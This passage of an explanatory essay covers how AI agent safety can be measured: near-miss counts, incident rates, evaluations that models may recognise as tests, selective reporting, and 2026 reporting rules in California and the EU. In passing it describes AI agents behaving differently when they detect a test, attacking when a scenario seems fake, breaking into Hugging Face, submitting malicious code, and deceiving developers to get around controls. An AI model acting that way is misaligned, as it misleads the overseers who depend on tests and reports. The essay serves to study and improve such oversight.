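For safety, the companies in the experiment have to be imitations, so the agents told that the companies are real are the ones being deceived. An agent that detects the deception may attack because nobody will be hurt, and the researchers would wrongly attribute the attack to its aims.

At the dam, the owner could replay old storms through the system twice, once with the original gauge readings and once with readings that engineers have corrected. If the harmful decisions disappear with the corrected readings, the owner should spend money on gauges. If the system still keeps the gate shut too long, its score or its model of the river is at fault. Harmful decisions might even increase if misreading had kept a system with a bad aim from doing more harm, and that would be the strongest evidence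 for the fear.

### Near misses and total use

Near misses are far more common than catastrophes, so counting them makes it possible to detect a change much sooner. If the gate systems had 30 near misses last year and 15 this year, with the same number of decisions, the improvement is probably real. Detecting the same improvement by counting catastrophes would take thousands of years.

A count of near misses is of little use without a count of decisions. A supplier with 30 near misses in a million decisions has a better record than one with 5 in 50,000, whose rate is more than three times as high. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows how hard it can be to work out such a rate, even for cars. The reported incidents involving autonomous vehicles came from several places over about twelve years, but the mileage data covered only California and only four of those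 years. Raw incident counts rose very slightly over time while the rate per million miles fell slightly, and both changes were small enough to be due to chance.

It helps to record what stopped each near miss. A person may have rejected the action, the system may have asked for help, a limit on its access may have blocked it, or the water may have stopped rising. In the 2026 incidents, a project's maintainer refused malicious code, while only an agent's own restraint stopped it from deleting machines at Hugging Face. If most near misses are stopped by people or by the system's own questions, that supports the second or third version of the reply. If most are stopped by luck, or if the rate of near misses climbs each time the owner gives the system more authority, that supports the fear.

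Near misses can mislead when they have different causes from catastrophes. Waymo reports that in 41% of its collisions the speed of either vehicle changed by less than one mile an hour. Halving the number of these minor collisions might not reduce fatal crashes. An owner should count an event as a near miss only if it would have done severe harm had one more thing gone wrong.

### Why good evidence is hard to get

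Many of these methods fail if a system can tell that it is being tested. Volkswagen deliberately designed its emissions software to do this. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did something similar when it wrongly reasoned that it must be in a simulation. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but takes a harmful action in 5% of the situations it believes are real. Testers will measure a rate of 1% when the true rate is 5%. Tests can also overstate the rate if a model does things in them that it would not do to real people.

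Testers can reduce the problem by replaying records of real work instead of inventing tasks. They can also ask the model to sort real sessions from tests. If it can't tell them apart, the results are more trustworthy. If it can, testers should compare how it behaves in the tests it recognises with how it behaves in the rest.

Kasirzadeh thinks passing a safety test could never fully guarantee safety, because the result depends on how inventive the testers were and because people may use a system in ways no tester tried. She suggests putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to release a powerful system, and releasing it in stages, starting under tight control. The dam's owner could begin by letting the system open the gate no more than a tenth of the way. This limits the harm while evidence accumulates, though a thousand good decisions under that limit will prove little about whether the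 system can safely decide when to open the gate fully.

Companies can also choose what to publish. Suppose 20 suppliers each average three serious incidents a year. Each has about a 5% chance of a year with none, so on average one of the 20 can advertise an incident-free year even though all of them are equally dangerous. Requiring companies to announce a test before running it and publish the result either way prevents this selective reporting.

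Even honest companies may count different things. Infobae reports 797 crashes involving Waymo cars in six months of federal records, which include any physical contact. IIHS researchers reviewed an earlier set of 736 crashes on public roads, involving several companies, and judged that only 22% were serious enough for a reasonable person to report to the police. Someone could therefore make driverless cars look dangerous or safe by choosing the definition. AI agents' failures have no agreed scale of severity, so a developer might class a deleted database as a minor incident even if the loss put a customer's small business under.

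### What developers must report in late 2026

Driverless cars have the most developed reporting rules. Since 2021 the US road safety regulator has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. But the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) points out that companies don't have to report how far their cars drive. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate those companies' crash rates. The president of IIHS praised Waymo's results but said the present system is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

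California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or to tell an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition covers catastrophic harm, death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. From January 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

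These summaries will probably leave out most near misses. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it would have counted only if regulators decided that the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the law specifies. The law also doesn't require developers to report how many actions their agents take, so nobody will be able to calculate an incident rate from the summaries.

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider than California's and includes serious harm to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But the AI Act does not require the office to publish the reports, so outside researchers may learn little from them.

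The Act's rules would produce better data by requiring high-risk systems to log their activity automatically and companies to keep the logs for at least six months. Researchers could use the dam's logs to count how many decisions the system made and how often engineers overruled it. Since the EU has postponed these rules, the first useful figures are unlikely before 2028.

Outside evaluators can look more closely, but they mostly need the developer's consent. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack on terms it agreed with OpenAI, and Britain's AI Security Institute has no general power to make a company hand over a model. California requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to outside evaluation of their riskiest models, with some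 exceptions.

These evaluations mainly provide evidence of what a model can do and how it behaves under test. They rarely include the people who will review its output at work, so they don't measure how often reviewers catch its errors. Without waiting for a new law, a developer could fill part of this gap by publishing, for each version of its agent, how many actions the agent took, how many a person approved first, and how many planted errors the reviewers caught.
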